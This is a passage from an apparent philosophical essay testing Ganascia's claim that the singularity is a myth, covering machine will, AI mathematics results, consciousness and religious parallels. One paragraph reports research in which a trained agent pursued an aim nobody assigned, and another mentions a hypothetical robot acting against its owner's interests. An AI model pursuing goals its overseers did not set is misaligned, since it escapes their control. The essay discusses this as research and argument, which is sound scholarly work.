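He applies the same distinction to autonomous weapons. A land mine already "selects" its target without a human, so he sees nothing new in a weapon that recognises tanks by their radar signature. A weapon that chose its own enemies would be new, but he sees no way to build one. His argument leaves out the many cases in between. A drone that searches a city for anyone matching a description makes many more decisions than a mine does, although it chose neither the war nor the description. Technical autonomy comes in degrees, and a machine can have a high degree of it without having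 any philosophical autonomy.

### Four steps from speed to will

The argument that computing power will not produce a will has four steps:

1. Computing speed is a quantity, so a faster computer performs the same kind of operations more often.
2. A learning program rewrites itself, but only from data and towards aims that people supply.
3. Machines may nevertheless come to outdo people at one task after another.
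4. None of this gives a machine a will, so it stays subject to human objectives.

Only part of this comes directly from Ganascia. Leroux and Larivée themselves argue that computing power is purely quantitative, and they do not cite his book for it. The remarks on learning, performance and the will come from his articles and the interview.

When the interviewer suggested that a machine might reprogram itself, Ganascia answered that this is the definition of machine learning and is nothing new. In training, a computer compares its output with a target and adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce the error. Engineers do not write the finished program by hand, but they choose the data and decide what counts as an error, and the adjustments do not change those choices.

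However, a machine may not learn the aim it is given. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right end. It had learned an aim that fitted the training data but that nobody had assigned. This is a counterexample to Ganascia's view that machines remain subject to the objectives people give them, though it is not philosophical autonomy, because the agent did not choose the aim either.

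### More of the same?

Leroux and Larivée argue that making a machine more complex does not give it new properties, and that exponential progress would make data processing more efficient but not more intelligent. A 1936 result by the British mathematician Alan Turing supports them up to a point. He showed that one simple machine can carry out any computation that another such machine can, given enough time and memory. Under those conditions, a slow computer can compute anything a fast one can. If having a will consists of running a certain program, then an old computer could have one too, though it would run the program very slowly, and if it consists of something else, more speed will not supply it.

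In practice, time and memory are limited, and a change in quantity can determine whether a machine is useful. Suppose a language model adds long numbers and gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰, which is about one in a thousand when p is 0.5, a third when p is 0.9, and nine in ten when p is 0.99. A gradual improvement in p therefore makes an almost useless calculator fairly reliable. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparently sudden leaps in AI come from all-or-nothing scoring like this.

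In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a more dramatic kind of change by comparing a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. When a neutron enters a pile below a critical size, it causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but above that size the disturbance keeps growing. Most minds, he thought, are "sub-critical" and respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical. He had no proof that it could, but his comparison shows that more of the same material can behave in a new way. Leroux and Larivée's general principle is therefore false, though this does not show that a will appears with size.

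### No ceiling on performance

Ganascia does not need that principle, because he is willing to accept that machines could have almost any ability. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that gave AI its name, conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" once people had described it precisely enough. In The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Ganascia extends the conjecture to scientific discovery and artistic creativity. He writes that more than sixty years of research have neither disproved the conjecture nor irrefutably proved it, and that it remains "both open and full of potential". Humour is the only dimension of intelligence he suggests as a possible exception.

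This separates him from critics who look for something that computers cannot do. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, doubted in the 1960s that computers would play good chess, and soon lost a game to one. Better test results do not undermine Ganascia's position in the same way. However, some of his remarks do predict limits on what machines can do, such as his forecast that they would not start writing great novels. In 2024 he also said that he enjoyed catching chatbots out with logic puzzles, and that they failed because they only select words according to probabilities. Those remarks are about performance, so better systems can prove them wrong.

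Ganascia cites Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences against AGI, but it also applies to the claim that machines will overtake humanity. In 1983 Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences, including the linguistic, the musical and the spatial, and he later added an eighth for understanding nature. Ganascia goes further and says that there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are people. If so, there is no single scale on which a machine could overtake humanity, and so no date when this would happen.

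Psychologists have found little support for the claim that these intelligences are separate. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, they have observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser and colleagues tested 200 adults on all eight of Gardner's intelligences. Most of the scores were correlated, though those for musical and bodily skills were much less so. Machine progress is still uneven, since a program can surpass every human at chess and be unable to make a joke. This is a reason to doubt that machines will overtake humans in a single moment, but it doesn't show that any particular ability is beyond their reach.

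### Do machines only process what people already know?

Leroux and Larivée attribute a stronger claim about what machines can do to Ganascia's book. They argue that the knowledge in a program that detects cancer on an X-ray comes from doctors who passed it on to the machine, and they cite the book for the statement that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes known information. This is hard to reconcile with Ganascia's article in The UNESCO Courier, published a year after the book, which lists among the achievements of AI that computers help to prove theorems and that machine learning automatically constructs knowledge from masses of data. Either the paraphrase overstates the book's claim, or Ganascia soon qualified it.

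The medical example was already doubtful in 2018. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, and it learned to tell men from women with high accuracy. Eye doctors could not do this and did not know it was possible. People had supplied the labels without specifying which visual signs the network should use.

Mathematics is a clearer test, because a correct proof of an open problem is new knowledge. Some of the 2026 results have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

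Benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from Epoch AI, are only limited evidence. The answers are already known, which makes marking straightforward. But it also means that a high score shows only that a machine can work out what an expert has already worked out, so open problems are a harder test. OpenAI also paid for much of the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems, so its models' scores should be treated with some caution. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the company itself says its existing maths benchmarks are saturated, meaning that scores can hardly rise further.

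The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed. That episode fits the book's claim, but three months later the claim no longer held. In January 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, reported that AI tools had solved problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another, more or less autonomously after some feedback on a first attempt. A computer had checked the proof, and Tao knew of no earlier published solution.

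On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a far larger collection, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Lean cannot establish that a result is new or important, and a person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

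Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the most famous claims in the collection, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to some problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

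How much the model did alone is also uncertain. OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

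A dispute about an earlier result bears on whether the machine was only processing what people knew. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). If the mathematicians are right, the central ideas were human, but if OpenAI is right, the solution would be the clearest case so far of a machine finding something people had sought for decades.

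Problem 728 alone refutes the claim that machines only process known information, at least in the ordinary sense of those words. Counting every theorem as known because it is implicit in the axioms would save the claim, but it would also mean that human mathematicians create no knowledge. Turing answered this defense in 1950, calling it a fallacy to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The passage appears in the interview with Visionary Marketing.

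These results weaken the argument about the will much less. OpenAI's staff chose the 4,000 problems the model worked on. Andler and Khamassi think that discussions of intelligence pay too little attention to the ability to notice a new problem and see why it is interesting. A model that proves hundreds of theorems on request has a great deal of technical autonomy, but someone else sets its goals.

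### Hurricanes and inventions

In *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo gives a reason why novel output might still not be invention. He describes a language model as calculating which words are likely to follow others in an enormous body of human writing. Its developers add some randomness, for example by drawing the next word at random from the most probable candidates, so that the same question does not always get the same answer. New patterns emerge from this mixture, as hurricanes do from the movement of air. Every hurricane is different and its exact form is unpredictable, but no one calls hurricanes creative. People find meaning in the model's patterns because humans wrote the text they come from.

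A method that looks for the most probable connections tends towards the average, and Longo contrasts this with what living things do. A jazz singer takes a risk in front of her audience when she changes a few notes of a standard. Astronomers who placed the sun at the centre could not have deduced that view from their data, he argues, and they adopted it against the common sense of their time. In his view, such inventions belong to a history and grow out of meaning, which began with animals moving their bodies through space.

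This could explain why a machine's results may be extraordinary and still not be comparable to human thought, which Ganascia mostly asserts. But Longo also sets limits on performance, and later results count against them. He claims that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, because such proofs need chains of connections too long for the models. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where such proofs are routine. His description also fits older models better than current ones. Developers now train models further by rewarding correct answers, which can favour an unusual argument over a typical one.

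Ganascia doesn't deny that machines can create. In the interview he accepts Turing's view that creating means producing something that surprises us, and he mentions the *Illiac Suite* of 1957, a string quartet composed with a computer. If he adopted Longo's account, he would have to give up this position or say that machines create in one sense but not in another.

### Pascal's calculating machine

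Ganascia discusses the will by citing Blaise Pascal, who built one of the first mechanical calculators in the 1640s. Pascal wrote in his *Pensées* that the machine's effects come nearer to thought than anything animals do, but that "it does nothing which would enable us to attribute will to it", as we do to animals. Ganascia says that computers are still like this machine, because they perform extraordinarily well but we have no reason to think that they want anything.

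Pascal's remark, however, is about evidence. We attribute a will to a dog because it looks for food, avoids pain and tries another way when something blocks its path. An adding machine does none of this, but some later machines do. Around 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that found their way back to a charging station when their batteries ran low. By Pascal's test, we would have grounds to attribute a will to a machine that behaved enough like an animal. Ganascia therefore needs a further reason to call such behaviour only an imitation.

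Unpredictability does not show that a machine has a will. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often. In the same paper, he described a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies. Ganascia cites this program himself, and it helps his case as much as it hurts it, because its replies are unpredictable even though it has no will. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in the person watching, and he noted that this objection led back to the question of consciousness.

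The American philosopher Daniel Dennett poses a more serious problem for Ganascia. Dennett observed that we can predict a chess computer's moves by calculating the behaviour of its circuits, by studying the design of its program, or by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. He called the last method the intentional stance, and it is usually the only practical one. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

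Ganascia cites Dennett in the interview to support the idea that we project a mind onto a machine. He sees it as a harmless manner of speaking when people say that a robot vacuum cleaner went into a corner because it knew there was dust there. Dennett, however, thought that such descriptions pick out real patterns in behaviour, and he was ready to describe even a thermostat this way, though its beliefs would be extremely simple. Many philosophers think the thermostat example shows that Dennett's standard for having beliefs is too low. They would side with Ganascia in requiring more than successful prediction, but they disagree about what else is needed.

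Ganascia could also grant that a chess computer wants to win but object that it did not choose this desire. People do not choose most of their desires either. Dennett imagines someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century and is frozen in a capsule protected by a robot. The robot's builders cannot foresee four centuries of dangers, so it must form its own plans, some of which may go against its owner's interests. Its purposes still derive from the person who ordered it. Dennett argues that natural selection similarly shaped human beings to preserve their genes, so if derived purposes are not real, neither are ours.

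The two cases differ because evolution never intended anything and cannot retrain us, whereas a company can usually retrain its model. But this difference concerns who has power over the machine, and a person whom others could reprogram might still have a will until they did so.

Harry Frankfurt proposed a less demanding standard in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). An addict may want a drug and also want that desire not to move him. On Frankfurt's view, someone is a person because he cares which of his desires he acts on, wherever they came from. This standard is closer to Kant's idea of adopting a rule than the example of the car that prefers the cinema is. No one has shown that a machine meets it, but neither people nor machines would have to invent their ends from nothing or escape all outside causes to do so.

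In his 2018 article, Ganascia gives another reason to deny that machines act for themselves. He writes that philosophers define an agent as the origin of an action, whereas a computer only carries out instructions through a chain of material causes that people have fully identified. But the developers of today's large neural networks cannot trace most of what happens inside them. Human brains also work through material causes. Unless Ganascia believes that something immaterial intervenes in the brain, he has to explain why one chain of causes can originate an action and another cannot.

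### Can a machine do everything without goals of its own?

Ganascia's position holds only if machines can keep gaining performance without gaining autonomy. Andler and Khamassi share much of his outlook but doubt this. They regard some autonomy as necessary for AGI, because a system must be able to decide what it needs to find out.

One example is a robot in a large maze. The programmer knows that the exit is in the north and rewards robots for getting closer to it. But if the only way out begins with a long detour to the south, robots that try it score badly, so the programmer discards them and never finds one that escapes. The remedy is to add a bonus for paths that no robot has tried. Robots then explore the south too, and eventually one gets out. In such experiments, the robots solve the harder problems only when they have some freedom to explore.

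Today's robots can also set themselves intermediate goals. A robot told to become unbeatable at chess might first recharge its battery, then practise handling the pieces, and then decide how many chess books to read before its next game. But a person still sets the final goal, and the robot cannot decide to watch others play instead.

Ganascia can therefore answer that, to perform well, a machine needs only technical autonomy, the freedom to choose its intermediate goals. This answer is consistent, but it makes technical autonomy much broader than choosing which streets to take. It would include deciding what to learn, which resources to obtain and how long to persist. Whether a machine without a will could do harm through such decisions is a separate question.

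### Three senses of consciousness

Behind the will, Ganascia sees the problem of consciousness, which he told Visionary Marketing is the heart of the matter. He distinguishes three meanings of the word:

- **Attribution.** People treat a machine as if it had a mind, as when they say that their phone's assistant is mistaken.
- **Reflection.** A system examines what it has done and does better next time. Ganascia accepts that machines can do this, and gives his own team's work on computational ethics as an example.
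- **Feeling.** A system has emotions, and so can want things for itself.

Ganascia thinks feeling is probably the most important aspect of consciousness, and he uses it to connect consciousness with the will. If a passenger asked a car with feelings to go to the beach, it might drive to the cinema instead because it dislikes sand and prefers clean car parks. He says such a machine would be a disaster and that fortunately it does not exist.

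In the same interview, Ganascia criticises *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (August 2023), an 88-page report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to Ganascia, the report holds that machines already show signs of consciousness and will soon be conscious. Its main conclusion, however, is that no current AI system appears to be conscious.

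Butlin and colleagues derived 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. For example, one theory holds that a mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so one indicator is whether an AI system has a workspace that does the same. They found that some existing systems had some of these properties, which may be what Ganascia meant by signs of consciousness, but they judged that none was a strong candidate for consciousness. They also saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems that satisfy the indicators. This is a weaker claim than predicting that machines will soon be conscious, because if the theories are wrong, a system could satisfy every indicator and still feel nothing.

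One of their indicators is agency. A system has agency if it learns from feedback and chooses actions to pursue goals, especially if it can balance competing goals. This is close to what Pascal saw in animals but not in his calculator, and engineers know how to build at least simple versions of it.

The report also depends on an explicit working hypothesis that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Many philosophers reject this. Ganascia could reject it too without giving up the Dartmouth conjecture, since simulating a function is not the same as feeling something. But he would need to say what feeling requires that computation lacks. He comes closest to this in the interview when he remarks that, in all his years of working on AI, he has never seen a "non-human mind".

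## In what sense is the singularity a myth?

With his arguments about chips and the will, Ganascia tries to show that believers in the singularity have no scientific grounds for it. When he calls it a myth, he also describes what kind of belief he takes it to be. The word can carry three different charges:

- The singularity is an old story in a new form, and it attracts people because it gives technical change a meaning.
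- It is an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world or of history. Some French critics compare it more narrowly with gnosis, which in certain ancient religious movements was the saving knowledge that frees the spirit from a flawed material world.
- It is a pseudo-science, a claim that borrows the form of science without its tests.

These charges need different evidence, and one can apply to a belief without the others. For example, most Christians hold an eschatology without presenting it as science, and astrology is a pseudo-science that is not about the end of history.

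### The artificial double

Ganascia's evidence for the first charge is that the story is much older than computers. In *Faut-il craindre l’intelligence artificielle ?*, a Paris Innovation Review interview about the book, he defines "strong" AI as the project of making an entity that really has its own intelligence. He traces it to an ancient idea that people could use knowledge to make a double of themselves, which might help or replace them. In *Intelligence artificielle*, Ganascia (2018) gives the golem as an example, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. He thinks Hawking, Musk and Kurzweil have revived this old idea.

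The likeness is real, but an old story can describe a real danger. In his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used folk tales about magic to explain the engineering problem that a machine may carry out an instruction literally and produce something its owner never wanted. The legend shows that people have long worried about their creations, and they may be right to worry.

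One can also call the singularity a myth without meaning it as a criticism. The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's forecast is accurate misunderstands prophecy. Nobody in 1914 could have predicted the century that followed, but science fiction still shows truthfully what its authors think human beings are and could become. Kurzweil himself could hardly accept this defence, because he gives dates, draws graphs and takes dozens of food supplements a day in the hope of living long enough to benefit.

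### An end of history

The publisher's blurb for Ganascia's book calls the singularity a new millenarianism. By the usual definition, from the historian Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a movement is millenarian if it expects a salvation that is collective, on this earth, imminent, total and miraculous. Kurzweil's singularity meets the first four conditions fairly well but not the fifth, because he expects engineers to bring it about without supernatural help.

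Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, had worked out a much more detailed comparison about a decade before Ganascia's book. He gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a set of ideas that the roboticist Hans Moravec developed in *Mind Children* (1988) and Kurzweil made popular. Geraci set their books beside ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation, whose authors expected God to defeat evil soon, establish a new kingdom and give the righteous glorified bodies to live in it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise what the modern authors believe:

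1. The world divides into mind and body, and likewise into software and hardware.
2. Human beings suffer from this, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
3. A glorious new world of computation will end the suffering.
4. People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Some of the parallels are specific. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. Moravec likewise expects robots to give humanity an easy life, which he compares to the Garden of Eden, before minds leave biology behind. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that Moravec and Kurzweil foresee a resurrection, in which powerful future minds simulate dead people so exactly that the copies count as the originals. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion, so hostile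 critics did not invent the religious reading.

This is better evidence than a general remark that the singularity sounds religious, because readers can check it in each book. It also applies to fewer writers. Geraci notes that Kevin Warwick, another author in the group, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Good's paper on the intelligence explosion includes neither uploading nor resurrection. "Apocalyptic AI" therefore describes Moravec and Kurzweil well, but not everyone who has expected machines to surpass us.

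Critics have since extended the charge from promises of salvation to warnings of disaster. In September 2026 an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and put the risk that AI exterminates humanity by the end of the decade at 10%. The French philosopher Marianne Durano, who also writes of "techno-messianism" in *IApocalypse* (2026), took the public reaction as a sign that the issue had become eschatological. But eschatologies present the end as certain and as the fulfilment of a plan, while Coxon described a 10% risk with no plan behind it. Durano's own view is in some ways closer to an eschatology, since she holds that human extinction has already begun, as people stop having children and robots take their place.

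### Gnosis and mind uploading

Mind uploading is the part of the story that most invites comparison with gnosis. In the usual proposal, a machine scans a brain finely enough to record every neuron and connection, programmers model how each one responds, and a computer runs the model. Nobody is close to doing this for a human. In 2024 a research consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also omits much of what a working model would need, such as the strength of each connection and how it changes.

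Leroux and Larivée argue that uploading presupposes dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate things, because otherwise there would be nothing to transfer. They find this surprising at a time when neuroscientists explain thought through the brain's biology. Many defenders of uploading, however, are materialists who think that a mind is a pattern of activity in the brain and could run on other hardware, as a program can run on two makes of computer. Their view doesn't require a soul, but it rests on the substantial assumption that what the hardware is made of makes no difference, which nobody has shown to be true of consciousness.

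A harder problem for the promise of immortality is that the copy may not be the same person as the original. If the scan leaves the original brain intact, two people will then remember the same childhood. The one in the original body will still die, and the existence of a copy does not obviously help him. Destroying the brain during the scan leaves only the copy, but does not make it any more the same person. Moravec accepts the copy as a continuation because he identifies a person with the pattern, but someone who doubts this has no reason to see uploading as an escape from death.

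The French philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier connects such hopes with gnosis. Besnier (2026) suggests that the gnostics' refusal of the world, which extended to hatred of the body, may have returned in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. He offers this as a hypothesis that earlier writers anticipated, including Raymond Ruyer and, indirectly, the philosopher Hans Jonas. Besnier (2023) also denies that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment, because they want to break with humanity rather than see it progress.

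Many of these critics use the account of gnosis in Jonas's *The Gnostic Religion* (1958). The movements he studied flourished in the first centuries AD and differed in detail, but he found a common outline that can be compared with the modern beliefs.

| Ancient gnosis | Singularity and uploading | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| The body is a prison for a divine spark. | The body slows thought and finally kills it. | Kurzweil objects that bodies wear out, and also hopes to repair them. |
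| Ignorant or hostile powers made the material world. | Matter is "dumb" until intelligence spreads through it. | Nobody made the world as a trap, and matter is the means of salvation. |
| A revelation teaches the spirit its true origin. | Science teaches engineers how to copy a mind. | The knowledge is technical, and it works for people who do not possess it. |
| The spirit leaves the world for a God outside it. | Minds move into computers and spread across space. | Computers are physical objects that need electricity, and no one leaves the universe. |
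| The world began with a fall that salvation undoes. | History has been rising since the Big Bang. | The two stories run in opposite directions. |

The first row shows the strongest likeness and is the one critics usually cite. The second and last rows concern the core of gnosticism as Jonas describes it, and there the likeness fails, because a gnostic wants to escape the cosmos, whereas Kurzweil wants to fill it. *Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?* (2019), which tests the label against Jonas's definition, similarly concludes that comparing transhumanism to religion is justified, but that gnosis is the wrong religion to compare it to.

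Using the term "gnostic" too freely is also risky, because a label that fits many movements tells us little about any one of them. In the 1950s the political philosopher Eric Voegelin applied the term to positivism, Marxism and Nazism, and VoegelinView's *Technological Religions* now locates the gnostic character of modernity in the enchantment with technology.

*Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?* proposes that transhumanism may be a new form of Joachimism instead. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot in southern Italy, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and some of his followers expected the third age to begin in 1260. This comparison fits Kurzweil better because Joachim's new age arrives within history, as the last of a series of stages, and some of his followers gave it a date. It also doesn't require a God who intervenes from outside at the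 end, and most believers in the singularity have no such God. *Le transhumanisme* (2019), from the same journal issue, describes transhumanism as a religion without a personal god but with something divine, and gives the singularity as its example.

### Kurzweil's six epochs and Teilhard's

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, is a much closer match for Kurzweil than Joachim is. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he described evolution as a rise in complexity and consciousness towards what he called the Omega Point. In *Theologies of Information*, Wiley (2017) compares Teilhard's stages with the six epochs in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

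| Stage | Teilhard | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formation of the earth | Physics and chemistry |
| 2 | Life | Life |
| 3 | Brains | Brains |
| 4 | Humankind | Technology |
| 5 | A web of thought around the earth | The singularity |
| 6 | Cosmic consciousness | The universe "wakes up" |

Wiley reports that Kurzweil never mentions Teilhard in his six-hundred-page book, and considers this significant because Teilhard's name appeared throughout the technology press in the 1990s. He concludes that Kurzweil's vision derives from theology rather than from a reasoned estimate of what is likely.

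The table only partly supports the claim that Kurzweil borrowed from Teilhard. Matter, life and brains did appear in that order, so any two histories of the universe would agree on the first three stages. Kurzweil could have kept silent about Teilhard to hide what he had borrowed, but he could equally have borrowed nothing. The sixth stage is better evidence, since nothing in biology suggests that the cosmos will become conscious, and two writers are less likely to reach that idea separately. Even there, Teilhard's Omega Point is ultimately Christ, whereas Kurzweil says that the awakened universe moves towards infinite knowledge and love but never quite reaches them.

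The idea could have spread through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and introduced the English translation of Teilhard's book two years later.

### Is it a pseudo-science?

Ganascia makes the third charge more carefully than his title suggests. He accuses believers in the singularity of bad reasoning but leaves open a small chance that they are right. In 20 Minutes' *Aucune machine ne sait à la fois jouer au poker et débarrasser la table* (2017), published a week after the book, he calls the singularity a buzzword without scientific foundation. He told Paris Innovation Review that the arguments for strong AI are fallacious and feed on science fiction, but added that, as a scientist, he does not rule out a machine with its own will. He thinks only that nothing in current technology gives a reason to expect one.

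Leroux and Larivée go further, drawing on three well-known theorists of science. They take from the philosopher Karl Popper the principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, which means it must rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so one black swan refutes it. If no possible observation could count against a claim, then no observation really supports it either.

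Whether the singularity passes this test depends on how someone states it. Compare two claims:

- A singularity will happen one day.
- A singularity will happen by the end of 2030.

No observation can refute the claim that a singularity will happen someday, because it could always come later. The claim that one will happen by the end of 2030 would be false if 2031 arrived without one. Vinge's forecast is close to the second kind, since he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030. Being surprised is weaker than being refuted, but by naming a year he accepted a test. Evidence could therefore count against the idea, at least in Vinge's version. Good's forecast for the twentieth century was also testable, and it has already failed.

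Leroux and Larivée object that the predictions differ too much, both in date and in form. Some people expect uploading, others conscious robots or enhanced brains, and they argue that if everything is true then nothing is. They are partly right, because a prediction that allows several routes is easier to satisfy than a prediction of one. But it could still turn out false if none of these happens by 2030. Disagreement between forecasters is also not a sign of pseudo-science, since each of them can be wrong separately. And the disagreement is smaller than Leroux and Larivée suggest. They say Kurzweil moved his date for the singularity forward to 2030, citing a newspaper story whose headline is about immortality, but his 2024 book keeps the date at 2045.

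How people respond when a predicted date passes matters more. Popper thought that Marx had made a testable prediction of revolution, and that his followers turned the theory into a pseudo-science by reinterpreting it to fit events. The same could happen to the singularity. If 2030 passes without any obvious break and believers say that the singularity happened gradually, or that the word never meant a single event, they will have made the idea impossible to refute and left it without content. Altman's remark that we are already in the singularity, with no decisive tipping point, is a step in that direction.

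A forecast can also avoid being tested because of the conditions attached to it. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a religious community founded in Bedford, England, in 1919. Its members believed that a sealed box of prophecies contained the secret of lasting peace, and they campaigned for the bishops of England to come and open it. The bishops did not come, so the belief was never tested. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion holds only "absent defeaters", and it would be just as hard to test if its defenders could invent a new defeater each time the prediction failed. But Chalmers listed his defeaters beforehand, and they include war. His list also answers, at least in his case, Leroux and Larivée's complaint that advocates rarely mention nuclear war.

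Their other two arguments are weaker. Thomas Kuhn described the history of science as a series of paradigms, shared frameworks that scientists replace when too many puzzles remain unsolved. Leroux and Larivée say that the singularity abandons a foundation of science because it would bring a final paradigm, in which robots eventually answer every question. But Kuhn was describing how science has developed, not laying down a rule that it must always continue this way, and forecasting the end of a process isn't unscientific just because the process has lasted a long time. Nor did Vinge promise a final framework. He expected humans to have to discard their models, which sounds more like a Kuhnian revolution than the end of such revolutions.

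They think the zeal of the singularity's promoters violates the norm of disinterestedness, which requires scientists to seek knowledge and not personal reward. They take this norm from the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton, however, attributed disinterestedness to institutions, where colleagues check each other's results and make cheating risky, rather than to unusual unselfishness in scientists. On that reading, the motives of Kurzweil or Musk don't show whether they violated the norm, but it is fair to criticize Kurzweil for making his case mainly in popular books, where no one had to approve it first. The criticism applies less to Chalmers and Hutter, who published in an academic journal and drew replies there.

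Ganascia cannot rely on Popper alone, because he regards AI as a science founded on the Dartmouth conjecture about simulating intelligence. He considers the conjecture fertile, though neither refuted nor proved, and it is hard to see how an experiment could refute it. If programmers fail to simulate humour, they may just not have found the right program yet. By Popper's test, the conjecture is therefore no more scientific than the claim that "a singularity will happen one day".

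Ganascia distinguishes the Dartmouth conjecture from the singularity by its usefulness. Researchers who accepted the conjecture went on to build chess programs, theorem provers and speech recognition. This standard resembles that of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programmes by whether they kept predicting new facts. It is a reasonable standard, but a programme may take a long time to meet it. When Ganascia was writing in 2017, hardly anyone could point to research that the idea of self-improving machines had made possible. Today laboratories measure how much of their own work AI does, and economists model the returns. This research does not yet amount to evidence for an explosion, but it makes "science fiction without experiments" a less accurate description than it was.

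### What a resemblance proves

Even if every element of the singularity had a counterpart in Revelation, it would not follow that the singularity is false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

A theory can resemble a religious story and still be right. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea of a beginning partly because it looked to him like the creation story in scientific form. The resemblance was obvious, and Lemaître's priesthood suggested a possible religious motive. But in 1965 physicists reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind, and most astronomers came to accept that Lemaître had been broadly right. Predictions of an ending can also resemble a religious story and still describe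 a real danger. A nuclear war would look very like an apocalypse, and the missiles needed to fight one already exist.

Geraci avoids the fallacy by taking no position on whether the promises of Apocalyptic AI are plausible. He holds that they matter either way because they shape public debate and funding. Ganascia goes further and tries to persuade people that the promises are unfounded.

The best defense of Ganascia treats the singularity's resemblance to myth as an explanation of why people believe in it. If a story about the end of the world appeals to people regardless of the evidence, the fact that many clever people accept it is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose someone gives the singularity a 10% chance, then learns that a large movement of engineers believes in it. She thinks such a movement would be 90% likely to form if a singularity were coming. If it would be only 10% likely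 to form otherwise, her estimate should rise to 50%. But if the story is so attractive that the movement would be 80% likely to form anyway, her estimate should rise only to about 11%.

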